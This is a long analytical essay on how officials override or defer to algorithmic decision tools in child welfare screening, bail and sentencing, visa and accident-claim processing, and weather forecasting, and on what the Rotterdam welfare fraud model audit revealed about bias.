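*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimates how Black and white children would have been affected if the county had let the tool decide, despite its faults. It compares the workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with better data from the county. The last row of the table shows a rule that investigated all children given the county's mandatory label and no others, with no overrides allowed.

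| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

If workers had followed the rule with a cutoff of 15, they would have investigated about 59% of these children instead of about 47%, which might explain some of the rule's wider gap. It can't explain all of it, because the mandatory label covers far fewer children than workers investigated and still has a larger gap than the workers' decisions do.

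The first two rows are almost the same. By saying that workers reduced the disparity, the researchers mean that workers avoided one the tool would have created on its own. Workers disagreed with the tool in both directions for both groups, rather than systematically favouring Black families. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a worker who discounted a parent's ten-year-old prison record because it had no bearing on the child's present situation. Black families are more likely to have such records if police and agencies have watched them more closely, so discounting old records could narrow the gap even if no one intends it to.

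A narrower gap isn't necessarily better for children. If Black children in the county were more often in danger, an equal rate of investigation would leave some of them without help. Knowing whether the tool or the workers made more accurate decisions would help settle this. In the original analysis, the tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate. With the new data, the workers were 2 points more accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is better.

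The measure counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or someone made another report within two months. This is unreliable because an investigation makes removal more likely, so the workers' decisions partly determine the outcomes used to judge them.

In 2016 the county was choosing between workers with the tool and workers without it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The tool narrowed this gap by an estimated 3.3 points, assuming that investigation rates for the two groups of children would otherwise have moved in parallel. In the highest band of scores, where most reports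 triggered the mandatory label, it narrowed a 9.2-point gap by 6 points. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the narrowing in the top band lasted.

Decisions also seem to have improved. The share of reports that workers closed without an investigation and that led to a foster placement within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that substantiated nothing fell by 18% for both groups. In the highest band, however, more families were investigated without a later foster placement. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, so an independent replication would be useful. Fogliato and colleagues studied a shorter period and found no significant change in disparities after the county introduced the tool.

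These results make it hard to say whether discretion helps or harms equality. Because workers were free to disagree with the tool, their decisions did not reproduce its larger gap. But the largest improvement came where the county had restricted that freedom, apparently because the label brought in high-risk white families whom workers used to pass over.

### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

In the early 2000s, Virginia began to score people convicted of certain non-violent crimes to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

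When the judges overruled the tool, they tended to favour young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. This is another case of the omitted payoff problem, and it limited what the tool could achieve, because judges didn't want to use youth the way the formula did.

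A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default, and seem to have done so most of the time. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) estimated that roughly nine in ten defendants would have avoided money bail at the first decision if judges had followed the recommendations, but fewer than a third did.

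In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright traced a growing racial gap to two sources, according to Fogliato and colleagues. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed it more often. According to Cheng and colleagues, decisions ended up more unequal than both the judges' earlier decisions and the recommendations.

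Overrides increased racial disparity in Kentucky and reduced it in Allegheny County. Geography explains part of the difference, because Allegheny's single hotline office can't have a gap between whiter and less white counties. The direction of the default also matters, because overriding Kentucky's lenient one meant harsher treatment, while overriding a mandatory label in Allegheny spared a family an investigation.

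A default can also change officials' decisions without giving them new information. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two can differ considerably. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation has some protection from blame if the defendant later commits a violent crime, which suggests that whether officials comply depends partly on who will be blamed.

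Fogliato and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that the large falls in imprisonment predicted by simulations have rarely happened in practice, mainly because judges differ so much in how far they follow the tools' recommendations.

### Officials who almost never disagree

In other systems, officials rarely overrule the tool. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to official statistics reported by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The usual explanations are that staff had little time, feared having to justify a change to their managers, and assumed that the computer was objective.

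Spanish police use VioGén to assess whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is likely to be attacked again. An officer fills in a form, the system proposes a risk level, and the level determines what protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. In an external audit published in 2022, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the proposed level in about 95% of cases. That figure predates VioGén 2, a revised version that Spain's interior ministry introduced in 2025. The ministry dropped the negligible-risk category in that version.

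Both figures may well reflect automation bias, but officials in both systems helped enter the answers that produced the result. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer a doubtful question in the way that raises her score, and will then have no reason to override it. The log would show agreement with the tool, even though the officer's judgement had decided the case.

Employment caseworkers don't always defer to such tools, either. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. An optional recommendation is easy to ignore, whereas in Poland the profile applied unless the clerk changed it.

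### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by promising that a person will check the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that provide for some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some let officials override the algorithm, and some require the involvement to be "meaningful", for instance by requiring training or explanations.

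Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. They find it hard to tell good predictions from bad ones, and they may follow bad advice or reject good advice. The policies also do harm by making it easier to adopt flawed tools. An agency can defend a tool by saying that an official can overrule it, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a system that somebody else chose and built.

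He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the official, but a promise to keep someone involved wouldn't count as evidence.

Workers in the Allegheny study limited the harm from a serious fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a reason to give officials real autonomy and to design tools that help them spot errors. The result is fairly easy to reconcile with Green's argument, because the workers had the original records, experience from before the tool and permission to disagree, which are the kinds of conditions an agency would have to demonstrate. The study is stronger evidence against the view that oversight can never work. Most of Green's evidence about human limits comes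 from experiments, and experiments on automation bias have had mixed results, as the previous section described.

Oversight may also be worthwhile even if officials catch few errors. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, reviewed a separate Allegheny programme that planned to use a model to offer voluntary help to families with new babies. He listed tasks that frontline staff do besides correcting predictions, such as helping people through complicated procedures and reporting what isn't working. He also recommended a second route into the programme, based on the judgement of trained staff, because a family that has just moved to the county may have no records for the model to use. Officials who review only the model's selections would miss such families.

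That recommendation seems to me a better answer to the problem than an official's final signature because it uses human judgement for work the model can't do, though it costs more.

### What an override rate leaves out

The override rates in this section range from under 1% in Poland to more than half in Kentucky, but they do not show whether officials were right. Overrides are also difficult to count. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that 34% of reports labelled mandatory ended without an investigation. Cheng and colleagues found a rate of 21%, but they counted children and used recalculated scores, a longer period and different exclusions.

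Agreement with a tool is equally ambiguous, because officials often reach the same decision without seeing its recommendation. The Dane County bail judge, for example, matched the recommendation almost as often without seeing it as after seeing it.

An agency cannot tell from the override rate alone how well officials choose which flags to dismiss. In the first section's example, one in five of the 5,000 flagged claims is wrong. Suppose officials dismiss 500 of the flags, an override rate of 10%. If they chose at random, about one in five of the dismissed claims would be wrong. The agency could find out how well they chose by checking a random 100 of the 500. If it found 5 wrong claims, the officials would be good at recognising false alarms. If it found 20, they would be doing no better than chance, and if it found 35, they would be doing worse.

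Whether the overrides helped depends on what happens when a claim is flagged. If a flag stops payment, the agency should act only on claims that are at least 80% likely to be wrong, given the harms assumed in the first section. Dismissing flags would then be an improvement even if 35% of the dismissed claims were wrong. Officials who judged claims poorly would still do good, because the threshold for flagging was far too low. Raising the threshold would help more than training the officials.

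The log described in the first section would give an agency part of what it needs to learn any of this. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the Allegheny fault only because the displayed scores had been kept, since nobody could reproduce them afterwards. The agency also needs to know what the official thought before seeing the score. Allegheny's procedure already provides this, because workers make a recommendation before they run the tool. The log should also include any later change to the answers or data, because officials could otherwise use such changes to override the tool without leaving a trace. A short reason for each override would help the agency tell whether the official had a new fact about the case or disagreed about what matters.

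Measuring outcomes is the hardest part of evaluating overrides. A benefits agency can recheck a random sample of the claims that officials released. A child protection agency can't easily investigate random families whom its workers decided to leave alone, so it needs outcomes that don't depend on its own decisions, such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial. It could also compare strict and lenient officials, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges, if it records who decided each case and assigns cases at random. Rittenhouse and colleagues couldn't treat Allegheny's assignments as random, so they could only estimate a range for the disparity that differences in risk don't explain. Forbidding overrides, as Australia has done in one programme, removes the need to evaluate them, but it also removes evidence of where officials think the formula fails.

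The people making the decisions also need to see the results. Before Allegheny introduced the tool, its call screeners didn't learn what happened to the families they had screened, except in rare cases when a child died or nearly died. A screener could make the same mistake for years without finding out.

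## Running records of systems that work without an official

When a system acts without an official, there are no overrides to study, so the remaining evidence is the agency's own record of how fast cases move and how often later checks reach the same result as the system. Canada and New Zealand have built systems that can approve applications but cannot refuse them.

### Canada's visitor visas

Applicants for a Canadian visitor visa must be eligible, which means meeting the programme's requirements, and admissible, which depends on matters such as security, criminal record and health. Since 2018 the federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used software that finds some applicants eligible without an officer. The software was first used for online applications from China and India. IRCC added a model for all other countries in January 2022,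 according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister.

Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, draws partly on interviews with public servants to describe how applications are sorted. The system first applies rules that experienced officers wrote, which send an application straight to an officer if it shows signs of trouble or needs an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. A second set of rules, which the department derived by machine learning, sorts the rest into three tiers. The system approves the eligibility of Tier 1 applicants, the simplest cases. Officers decide the eligibility of everyone in Tiers 2 and 3. For all three tiers, officers also check admissibility and make the final decision.

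A Tier 1 applicant's file does reach an official, but eligibility is normally settled by then. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* states that the officer can overturn the machine's approval. But Nalbandian reports that in the pilot, the department told officers not to revisit the approval unless they found something during the admissibility check or while verifying the passport.

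The machine-learned rules come from a decision tree, which repeatedly splits past applications by facts about the applicant. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's account that draws on documents released under access-to-information law, explains that the software tries millions of combinations of facts and turns a combination into a rule when it has consistently led to the same outcome. The target variable is an officer's past decision, so the rules identify people whom an officer would probably have approved, not necessarily people who will go home on time.

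IRCC also uses automation for other applications, and its *Uses of technology across the department* describes which step each tool automates. A selection of these tools shows how the method varies with the step.

| Application | What the system can approve with no officer | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from abroad | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Spouse or partner | Eligibility of applicant and sponsor | Officers and machine learning |
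| Privately sponsored refugee | The sponsor's part only | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorization | Everything, including the final decision | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary measure) | Everything, including the final decision | Officers |

The software is rule-based in both streams where an application can go through with no officer involved at any stage. France's family benefits agency divides its checks in a similar way. Record matching runs unattended, while cases selected by the statistical score go to a person.

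### What the Canadian figures measure

The department's main claim about speed is that the system lets it assess the eligibility of non-complex files 87% faster. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives the figure without explaining the calculation. It could mean that each assessment takes 87% less time, which would cut a ten-minute task to 1.3 minutes, or that the department assesses 87% more files an hour, which would cut it to about 5.3 minutes.

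Under either reading, the 87% figure covers one step for one group of applicants, so the overall saving in officer time depends on the size of that group, which neither the 2022 briefing nor the 2026 note gives. If 40% of applications passed through Tier 1 and eligibility normally took up half of an officer's time on a file, cutting that half by 87% would save about 17% of officers' time overall. That would still be useful to a busy visa office. Applicants may notice a smaller change, because a file can spend most of its time waiting for someone to open it.

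IRCC checks the system's accuracy daily by sending officers 10% of the applications that the system has approved. The officers decide eligibility again without knowing that the system has already done so. Nalbandian reports that they agreed with the system 99% of the time from the launch until February 2020. This is better evidence than an override rate, because officers can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. A fall in agreement could also reveal drift, which the department needed to watch for because it fitted the first models to applications from 2015 to 2017 and didn't update them until January 2022.

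If the 99% holds for all Tier 1 files, officers would have refused about 1,000 of every 100,000 applicants whom the system found eligible. The daily check would pick up around 100 of them. The other 900 would go on to the admissibility check with their eligibility settled.

But a disagreement doesn't show that the machine was wrong. Officers also disagree with each other, as the asylum and disability figures in an earlier section showed, and two officers given the same 10,000 files might well disagree on more than 100. To interpret the 99% agreement rate, the department would have to send some files to two officers and compare their decisions. The applications in the check are also the easiest ones, which almost any sensible procedure would approve.

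The better test would be what visitors do after they arrive. Nalbandian reports that IRCC tracks adverse behaviour by the people it admits, but could not find out how it records this behaviour or uses it to revise the models. Even complete records would cover only people who received a visa. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have left on time, so the problem of selective labels remains. The National Research Council reviewed the method before the launch and called it excellent, but it is also part of the Canadian government, so all of these assessments come from within government.

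### New Zealand's accident claims

New Zealand's state accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), can settle a claim on a statistical prediction alone. An injured person's doctor sends ACC a claim form, and ACC decides whether to cover the injury. Before the new system, staff processed about two million claims a year by hand. ACC's *Claims approval process* reports that around 96% of these were straightforward and that staff approved them without asking for anything further.

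The automated process dates from September 2018. It has three parts, which ACC's *Claims approval privacy impact assessment* (2018) calls the Accident Description Service, the Claim Type Service and the Cover Decision Service. The last combines written rules with a statistical model that ACC built from 12 million anonymised claims lodged between 2010 and 2016. The model estimates the probability that a claim will be accepted. ACC's *Claims approval technical summary* explains that the system can accept a claim or refer it to a member of staff, but can't decline one. Special types of claim, such as dental claims and claims for injuries caused by medical treatment, go to the teams that deal with them.

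ACC's *How we assess claims* gives the example of a man who sprains his ankle while walking his dog. His doctor submits the claim, ACC decides at once, and he can take his claim number to a physiotherapist as soon as he gets a text message. eHealthNews.nz reports that the text can arrive within seconds, while the patient is still at the surgery, and that claimants used to wait weeks for a letter. It also says the system can cope with a surge of claims like the one after the Christchurch earthquake.

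Some of this saving comes from ACC's switch from posted letters to text messages, which it made when it automated the decision. Clerks could also have sent texts. The model itself removes the wait for a clerk. That wait grows when claims surge, as they do after an earthquake, so the average saving may understate the system's value to the insurer.

The 96% figure describes how staff handled claims before automation. The share that the machine now accepts could be lower. If the machine did accept exactly that 96%, staff would still have about 80,000 claims a year to examine. A high rate of agreement with staff would prove little here, because a rule that accepted every claim would have matched their decisions at least 96% of the time.

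ACC is more open with claimants than IRCC is with visa applicants. According to ACC's *Explaining your claim information*, claimants can see their "probability of acceptance" score and a log of the rules that affected the decision. IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud. The higher stakes of visa decisions may justify some of the difference. Someone who learned the visa rules could shape an application to fit Tier 1, and an undeserved visa is worth more than undeserved physiotherapy sessions. But the secrecy means outsiders can't check whether the rules make sense.

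### Disability claims in the United States

The US Social Security Administration uses a computer model to decide which new disability claims to handle first. The model, part of the Quick Disability Determination process, scores claims and selects those that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence should be easy to obtain. No official takes part in the selection. An examiner at a state agency then decides the claim, so the model can't award a benefit. If the examiner can't promptly approve a selected claim in full, it returns to the ordinary process, which also handles the unselected claims.

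When the agency announced in 2007 that it would extend the process nationwide, it reported that the model had picked out slightly under 3% of new claims in a New England trial. Examiners had decided 97% of these within 21 days, and the average decision time was 11 days. Ordinary claims took roughly three months at the time.

The gap between 11 days and three months overstates the model's effect. The model selected claims partly because their evidence was easy to get, and such claims would have been decided faster than average anyway. A fair comparison would randomly leave half of the equally high-scoring claims in the ordinary process, but the agency's figures don't come from such a test. For someone with a terminal illness, though, moving to the front of the queue might matter more than anything else the agency could do.

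### A machine that can only approve

ACC and IRCC both promise that a person will make every refusal. This protects applicants from the worst outcome of automation, in which a formula denies them something they are entitled to and they have to get the decision corrected. It also protects the agencies, because people who get what they asked for seldom sue.

Whether to approve without a review depends on what the review would achieve. Let p be the probability that an application is sound, c the cost of reviewing it, C the harm done by a wrong approval, and d the share of unsound applications that a reviewer would catch. A review prevents harm of (1 − p) × d × C on average, so it isn't worth its cost when

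p > 1 − c / (d × C)

If a review costs $20, a wrong approval costs $500 and reviewers catch every unsound application, the agency should approve automatically when the probability that an application is sound exceeds 96%. If reviewers catch only half, the cutoff falls to 92%. The review cost c should also include the delay to the applicant, and adding $20 for that delay would lower the 92% cutoff to 84%. Weak human review is therefore an argument for more automation, provided that wrong approvals cost fairly little. Claims for sprained ankles easily meet that condition. Visas are harder to judge because there is no agreed figure for the cost of a visitor overstaying.

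Wrong approvals are also hard to detect. An agency learns of some wrongful refusals because people appeal them, but a person who is wrongly approved has no reason to complain. Without a random check like Canada's, an approve-only system can look faultless while errors build up, especially once people learn what kind of application it approves.

Applicants whom the machine doesn't approve face a less obvious disadvantage. Suppose 90 of 100 applications deserve approval, and the machine approves 60 of these and nothing else. Of the 40 that remain, 30 deserve approval, so the share of deserving applications has dropped from 90% to 75%. An officer who knows that the machine didn't approve a file has a statistical reason to be more suspicious of it, even though most such files deserve approval. IRCC acknowledges this danger and trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval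 doesn't mean they should refuse an application. It states that officers still approve most non-routine applications for visitor records, which are issued to people already in Canada.

It isn't clear how well the training works. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once a system has marked it high-risk. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. Lawyers mostly see applicants who have had trouble, so her impression may not be typical. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, makes a procedural complaint that is easier to check. She says that applicants have no formal way to challenge the tier they are assigned, and that the records they can obtain don't plainly show whether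 automated triage played a part.

The promise never to refuse an application also covers only part of what the software does. Since 2023 IRCC has had a separate tool that looks for patterns in cases where officers confirmed an attempt to misuse the system, such as a forged document. The department uses these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. It doesn't pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide individual cases, which should limit automation bias. Still, extra verification takes time, and the delay can make an applicant miss a trip even without a refusal.

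#### Who waits

Automating the easy cases can shorten the wait for all applicants or only for those with easy cases. Suppose an office receives 6,000 routine applications a month that take ten minutes each, and 4,000 complex ones that take half an hour each. It needs 3,000 hours of officers' time a month. If a machine takes over all the routine applications, it frees 1,000 hours, enough to decide another 2,000 complex applications a month and clear a backlog. If the office cuts its staff by a third instead, routine applicants get faster answers and the others wait as long as before.

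IRCC and ACC both say they aim for the first of these outcomes, in which staff spend more time on complex cases. IRCC adds in its 2026 note that its staffing reductions are not linked to AI tools. But if staff numbers fall for another reason, the freed hours still won't go to complex cases. Comparing waiting times before and after automation for the applications that the machine doesn't approve would show whether they do, but the 87% figure excludes those applications.

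People already known to the state gain most. IRCC gives the example of certain applicants it has approved to visit in the past ten years. A first-time visitor with an equally good case has no such history and is more likely to wait for an officer. A count of refusals would miss this disadvantage because the visitor has not been refused.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's official impact assessment of the visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit, and concludes that the assessment doesn't adequately capture the harm of waiting and uncertainty. New Canadian Media's report on the research mentions disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, and notes that the department rates such effects as moderate and reversible at most. People who post on a forum are probably more anxious or unlucky than the average applicant, so the posts can't establish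 how common these harms are. But they show that a visa that arrives after the wedding can be worth little, even though it is officially recorded as an approval.

### Consistency without correctness

A fixed set of rules treats identical records identically, but only in the cases the machine decides. Two similar applications that fall just either side of the cutoff for Tier 1 can be handled quite differently, and the outcome of the one that goes to an officer still depends on which officer reviews it.

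The Canadian and New Zealand models both learned from earlier decisions by staff. If most officers made the same mistake about a certain kind of applicant, the model will learn to repeat it, and a comparison with today's officers may make the mistake look correct. High agreement shows that automation has preserved the agency's practice at lower cost. Judging whether that practice was any good requires an outcome that the agency doesn't decide itself.

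### Weather forecasts with and without people

Weather services observe the outcome every day, whatever they forecast, so selective labels aren't a problem. They also keep both the raw model output and the forecaster's adjusted version. If people can improve on a formula anywhere, these records should show it.

The US Weather Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, has compared its forecasters with computer models for decades. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) examined its forecasts of where at least an inch of rain would fall in 24 hours. Over about two decades, the forecasters' predictions for the first day ahead were 20 to 40% better than those of the two main American models. They were 5 to 15% better than those of the leading European model. Several of the researchers worked at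 the center, so these figures are self-reported, though they are based on rainfall that anyone can measure.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the threat score, which divides the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed by the area where it was either forecast or observed. If a model predicts heavy rain in 100 squares of a map, heavy rain falls in 100 squares, and 50 of them overlap, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A forecaster who also predicted 100 squares but got 60 right would score 60/140, or 0.43, an improvement of nearly 30%. A modest shift in the forecast rain area can therefore raise the score by a large percentage.

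Results were more mixed for temperature forecasts several days ahead. The forecasters beat a standard statistical correction of the American model, and their gains were generally large when they changed its temperature by 8°F or more. But they didn't beat the best automated product, which combined many model runs, corrected their known biases and adjusted them to local terrain. A forecaster who improves on raw output may be making corrections that a better formula could also make. For an agency considering automation, the fair comparison is therefore between its staff and the best formula it could run, even if it currently uses a different one.

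These forecasters also work in unusually good conditions for learning, and an officer who approves visas has almost none of these conditions. The forecasters see several models side by side, they find out within days whether they were right, and the center measures their performance.

### A growth forecast that nobody adjusts

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes GDPNow, a running estimate of American economic growth in the current quarter. The model takes in monthly data as they appear, estimates 13 components of GDP and adds them up. It costs little to run, and the bank makes no subjective adjustments to the result. In the 2014 working paper that introduced it, the economist Patrick Higgins found that its forecasts were only slightly less accurate than the consensus of the Blue Chip survey, which combines the forecasts of dozens of economists, many of whom use models of their own.

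In the first quarter of 2025, the model's estimate of growth was far too low, and nobody was allowed to intervene. American firms had imported an unusually large amount of gold before expected tariffs. Official GDP figures exclude gold bought as an investment, but the model's trade data included it, so the imports sharply lowered the estimate. The model's final estimate was an annual rate of −2.7%. The first official figure was −0.3%, and professional forecasters had mostly expected growth near zero.

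The gold was a broken leg in Meehl's sense, and the bank's economists saw the problem weeks beforehand. They left the standard estimate alone and published a second version of the model that removed gold. Its estimate of −1.5% was closer, but still too low. This approach let them use what they knew while keeping a public record of both versions, so anyone could check afterwards whether the change had helped. An agency could likewise treat its officials' overrides as proposals for a revised rule, and test that rule alongside the old one.

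### Machine-learned weather models since 2025

The models that forecasters have to beat have changed since Novak and colleagues' study. Traditional weather models calculate the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while machine-learned models estimate its next state from decades of past weather. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model in its regular service, alongside its physical model. The Centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

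The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025 with a group of machine-learned global models. The agency reported that one of them needs about 0.3% of the computing power the traditional model uses for a forecast of the same length, and that combining machine-learned and physical forecasts worked better than using either kind alone. Both organisations are describing their own products, but other weather services can check the forecasts against the same observations.

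The 20 to 40% advantage of 2014 therefore can't be assumed to hold today, because both forecasters and any system that would replace them now start from better guidance. The new models have known weaknesses that a person can allow for. The first version of the American model was better at predicting a tropical cyclone's track at longer range but worse at predicting its intensity. A forecaster who knows this can take the track from one model and the intensity from another, until someone programs the software to do the same.

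## Audits of the data and the models

Records of a system's operation show what it did, but rarely why it treated one person differently from another. An auditor with the code, the fitted model and the training data can change one fact in a person's file and see how the score changes. The auditor can also count how many people from each group are in the training data and examine how they came to be included.

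An overall accuracy figure can hide differences between groups because it averages over everyone. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, and 200 claims in each group are wrong. A model flags 100 claims in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 200 in group B, 50 of them correctly. Overall, 30% of its flags are right, but it wrongly flags 60 of the 800 people with correct claims in group A and 150 of the 800 in group B.

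### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking European governments how their fraud models worked. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam provided a trained model. The city refused to release the training data, but had accidentally left a version without names in the code of a file of charts. The data did not include the results of the investigations, which limited what the journalists could test.

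Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some had to produce bank statements, and investigators went into the homes of others and counted toothbrushes.

The model used 315 variables and 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and assigns the person a number. The fitting procedure builds the trees one after another, so each corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the 500 numbers and rescales the total to a score between 0 and 1.

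In a regression like Cnaf's, a given fact multiplies the odds by the same amount for everyone, whereas in Rotterdam's model its effect depends on the person's other facts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story that Lighthouse Reports produced with the magazine WIRED, gives the example of a typical 30-year-old man who ranks 16,815th, counting up from the lowest risk. Changing his sex to female raises the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children raises it by another 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. Together, these changes bring the rank to above 28,700, well inside the top tenth that the city might investigate. Making the same changes in a different order could produce steps of different sizes.

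Caseworkers' judgements supplied 54 of the variables, including assessments of a person's appearance and attitude. The software recorded a field for general comments as 1 if the caseworker had written a comment and 0 if not. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that the person did want to achieve results. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model would use their notes.

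Recording more of what officials know can, in principle, let a formula use their contextual judgement. Here the conversion recorded only that the caseworker had written something and discarded what they meant. Another variable recorded the language a person spoke. About half of the people in the data had the code 0 for it, and the city could not say what the code meant.

### Which groups scored higher

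Lighthouse Reports ran two tests on each variable. The simpler one, statistical parity, checks whether two groups are equally likely to receive a high score:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d is 1 if a person's score is in the top tenth, and G is the person's group. For the other test, the journalists made two copies of the data, recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both.

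The tests can produce quite different results. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents tend to have in common. By contrast, the gap between women and men widened when only gender changed. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real files and almost 0.02 higher in this test.

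Language had a larger effect. About 20 variables concerned language, and changing the data so that everyone had poor Dutch made people 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth as changing it so that everyone had good Dutch. The model did not use ethnicity, but in Rotterdam the language variables are partly a proxy for it. Combinations of traits could have an even larger effect. A copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother produced over five times as many high scores as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

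These gaps do not prove that the model was wrong about any group. If people with poor Dutch misunderstand the reporting rules more often, an accurate model of rule-breaking would give them higher scores. Testing this requires the investigation results, which the city withheld. Even if the predictions were accurate, many people would object to selecting someone for a home visit because they speak poor Dutch.

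The model's treatment of young people was a defect regardless of how often they actually broke the rules. Age influenced the score more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. Yet only 52 of the 12,707 people in Rotterdam's training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample of that size would have included about 880. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random and half of them had broken a rule, the true rate for people under 27 could plausibly have been anywhere from 36% to 64%.

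The city's internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly harsh if the 50% refers to the people at the top of the list. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases, so 1,000 investigations using the model would find about 315 violations, compared with 210 under random selection, and the other 685 would find nothing.

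### Labels from past enforcement

The target variable was whether an earlier investigation had found a violation. It did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, and it existed only for people the city had chosen to investigate. The city had chosen some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in themed checks, such as checks on all the men in one postcode.

Mixing cases that were selected in different ways can make groups look different when they aren't. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break a rule. The city investigates men at random and finds violations in 20% of cases. It investigates women only after tips, which are right half the time. In the training data, women look two and a half times as risky as men, and a model will learn this even if no official has treated a woman unfairly. Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups this affected in Rotterdam,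 because the city didn't disclose how it had selected each person.

The selection also inflated the scores. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule (odds of 1), compared with 21% in the random checks (odds of 0.27). If this were the only difference between the two populations, a score of 0.7 (odds of 2.33) would correspond to real odds of about 0.62. That is a risk of 38%, rather than the 70% an official would assume by reading the score as a probability.

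Rotterdam retrained the model every year, partly on the results of investigations that the model had prompted. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, takes the usual example of such feedback from policing. Police send more officers to a neighbourhood that a model rates as risky, and they make more arrests there. When the model is retrained on arrests, it rates the neighbourhood as riskier still, even if crime has not changed.

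The loop probably worked differently in Rotterdam, because the city recorded whether each investigation found a violation instead of just counting violations. If the model overestimated a group's risk, investigators would find few violations, and retraining could correct the error, provided they looked equally hard at everyone. If it underestimated a group's risk, it would select nobody from that group for investigation, so its selections would produce no evidence of the error. The city kept some random and themed checks, which gave it a chance to notice such errors.

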